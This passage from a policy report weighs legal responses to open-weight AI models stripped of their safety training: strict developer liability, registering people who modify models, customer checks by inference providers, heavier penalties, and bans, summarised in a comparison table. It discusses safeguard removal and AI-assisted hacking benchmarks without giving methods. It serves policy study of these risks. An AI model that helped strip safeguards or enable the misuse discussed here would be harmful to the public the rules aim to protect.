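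The evidence on hacking is mixed. According to Axios, GLM-5.2 was the Chinese model that helped Hugging Face investigate the attack on its systems. In August, researchers at the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents against Taiwan's government. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that the threat may be smaller than feared, because in July Kimi K3 failed to run code of its choice on the target in any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so in an average of 20. But that result became less reassuring within weeks, when GLM-5.3's published overall score on the same benchmark was 54.4%, compared with 32.2% for Kimi K3.

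Both sides have money at stake. Shepard (2026) notes that wider use of open-weight models could help companies like Nvidia sell more chips, while Anthropic sells access to closed models that compete with open-weight ones. Amodei's worry about biology depends on how slow medical defences would be.

The signatories were arguing for the right to publish weights, which a ban on stripping would leave legal. But their argument about defence counts against the broad ban, which would stop security teams from reducing a model's refusals.

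### Making developers pay for the harm

Lawmakers could let developers publish whatever models they like but make them pay for any harm that results. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, summarises a model bill of this kind in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026). Developers would be strictly liable for catastrophic harm, so victims would not have to show that the company had been careless or the model defective. A harm would count as catastrophic if it killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, caused at least $1 billion in property damage or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure.

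Another rule would make a developer that published weights liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any altered version. Researchers have been warning about stripping since 2023, so a developer could hardly call it unforeseeable. Victims could claim compensation even if nobody identified the person who stripped the model. They could also claim if the attacker had used the original model, or had added dangerous knowledge without removing any refusals.

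The bill covers only models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, which excludes most stripped models in circulation. Ordinary fraud would rarely reach the thresholds. The bill also exempts companies that only deploy a model, so it might not cover a business selling access to a stripped one, though other laws would still apply.

The cost to open release could be large. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe that costs $10 billion (both figures are invented). Over five years, the expected liability is:

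$$5 \times 0.001 \times \$10\text{ billion} = \$50\text{ million}$$

A company with a large hosted business could pay $50 million, but one that gives its weights away has no income from them to cover it. An insurer would probably charge more than that because nobody knows the real probability.

Developers would object that they are paying for a stranger's crime. The institute answers that developing such models is like storing explosives, an activity for which the law already makes companies pay for accidents however careful they were. This addresses the complaint about fairness better than the practical problems. A catastrophe could cost more than the developer owns, and American victims might struggle to collect from a Chinese company. Victims would also have to prove that the model caused the harm, when the only record might be on the attacker's computer.

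### Registering people who modify models

Williams and colleagues consider three ways to deal with risky modifications. Governments could regulate the people who make them, require the original developers to guard against them, or rely on voluntary guidance and ordinary negligence law. Many duties on the original developer would be impractical for open-weight models.

Williams and colleagues would still start by issuing guidance and requiring developers to consider likely modifications when they assess a model's risks. They would regulate people who modify models only if the danger remained unacceptable. The rules they sketch would apply to anyone who alters a regulated model and either knowingly makes a significant change to its safeguards or has other reasons to think the change creates an unacceptable risk. That person would have to register, describe the change and its purpose, and show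 that the risk was acceptable, for example by keeping the model in a restricted environment.

This would cover someone who trains a model on dangerous virology but leaves its refusals intact, which a ban on stripping safety training would not. Adding capabilities to an existing model can be cheap. Williams and colleagues cite a study in which most of the improvements tested raised a model's scores more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, while fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

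The scheme would also be less restrictive than the broad ban. Researchers could strip safety training from a regulated model if they controlled the risk, and a hobbyist who altered a small, unregulated model would have no duties. Developers could still release model weights openly, though some people might stop adapting the largest models to avoid the paperwork.

Criminals won't register, so the work of registering would fall mostly on honest people. But a registration rule would still make prosecution easier. To convict a public supplier who ignored it, prosecutors would need to show that the supplier knowingly altered the safeguards and didn't register. They wouldn't have to prove any plan to help a criminal.

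### Checking who rents the hardware

The director of Tech Against Terrorism also wants inference providers to make proportionate checks on customers who run stripped models at scale. A provider could verify a customer's identity, ask what the model is for, keep records and investigate complaints, much as a bank does with a new business account.

These checks could catch misuse of the strongest models because few people can run those models at home. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, so at one byte each, its weights alone fill about 753 gigabytes of memory. The weights of a common stripped model with 8 billion parameters fill only 8 gigabytes, so people can run it at home, where the checks would miss it.

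If the duty applied only to stripped models, cloud companies would have to inspect customers' private work to find them. They could rely on their own billing records instead if it applied to anyone who rented enough hardware to run a leading model. This broader duty would also cover customers who misuse a model that rarely refuses or who strip a model on a rented machine, neither of which the distribution ban forbids.

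Requiring companies that rent out hardware to check their customers would barely affect open release, since anyone could still download the weights. People without their own hardware would lose some privacy, which matters to journalists and dissidents as well as criminals. Fraudsters are good at passing such checks because they can set up a company and give a plausible reason for renting. Others could rent from a provider in a country without the rule.

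### Heavier penalties for harmful use

The simplest alternative is to punish crimes more severely when the offender used AI. This would cover fraud, hacking and violence committed with any model, including closed ones, and would not burden research or the release of open-weight models.

Longer sentences for crimes committed with AI would probably deter few people. In a 2013 review, the criminologist Daniel Nagin found much more consistent evidence that the chance of being caught deters crime than that the severity of the sentence does. An attacker who expects to die won't care about either. If the longer sentences applied only to crimes committed with stripped models, a fraudster who got help by lying to an ordinary chatbot would serve less time for the same fraud, which is hard to justify.

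A law against preparing an attack would be more useful, because the police could act before anyone was hurt. Britain's Terrorism Act 2006 already makes it a crime to prepare an act of terrorism, whatever tools the person uses, with a maximum sentence of life in prison. Such a law covers much of what the narrow ban is meant to prevent, and no one has to establish whether the model had lost its refusals.

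### The rules and the offences compared

The table leaves out any research exemption from the three offences. The mandatory tests are assumed to include stripping the model first, since they would not reveal the danger otherwise. Of the rules here, only those tests could stop people from stripping a future model in private, by blocking the release of its weights.

| Rule | Misuse it reaches | How enforceable it is | Cost to research |
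|---|---|---|---|
| Broad ban | Any use of a stripped model, but not of one that rarely refused | Good against companies, very poor in private homes | Very high |
| Distribution ban | Use of stripped models from public hubs and providers | Good at home, poor abroad | Moderate, because researchers can't share stripped weights |
| Narrow ban | Stripping or supplying a model for a mass-casualty or infrastructure attack | Poor, because police must find the plan and prove intent | Almost none |
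| Developers strip their own models and publish the results | None directly, though the results may stop a release | Good for domestic developers, if outsiders repeat the tests | None, and researchers gain data |
| Mandatory tests | All public misuse of the weights of models that fail | Good for domestic developers, poor for foreign ones without an agreement | High for the most capable models, none for exempt ones |
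| Delayed release | Misuse during the delay, and attacks on flaws that defenders fix in time | Good for domestic developers | Low if the delay is short |
| Developer liability | Catastrophic harm from any version of a very large model | Uncertain, because victims must prove the cause and collect the money | Indirect, through fewer open releases |
| Registration of modifiers | Risky changes to regulated models, including added knowledge | Good against public suppliers, poor in private homes | Moderate, mostly paperwork |
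| Checks by inference providers | Misuse of models too large to run at home | Good for large domestic providers, poor abroad | Low, with some loss of privacy |
| Heavier penalties | Crimes committed with any model, after the fact | Same as for the underlying crime | None |
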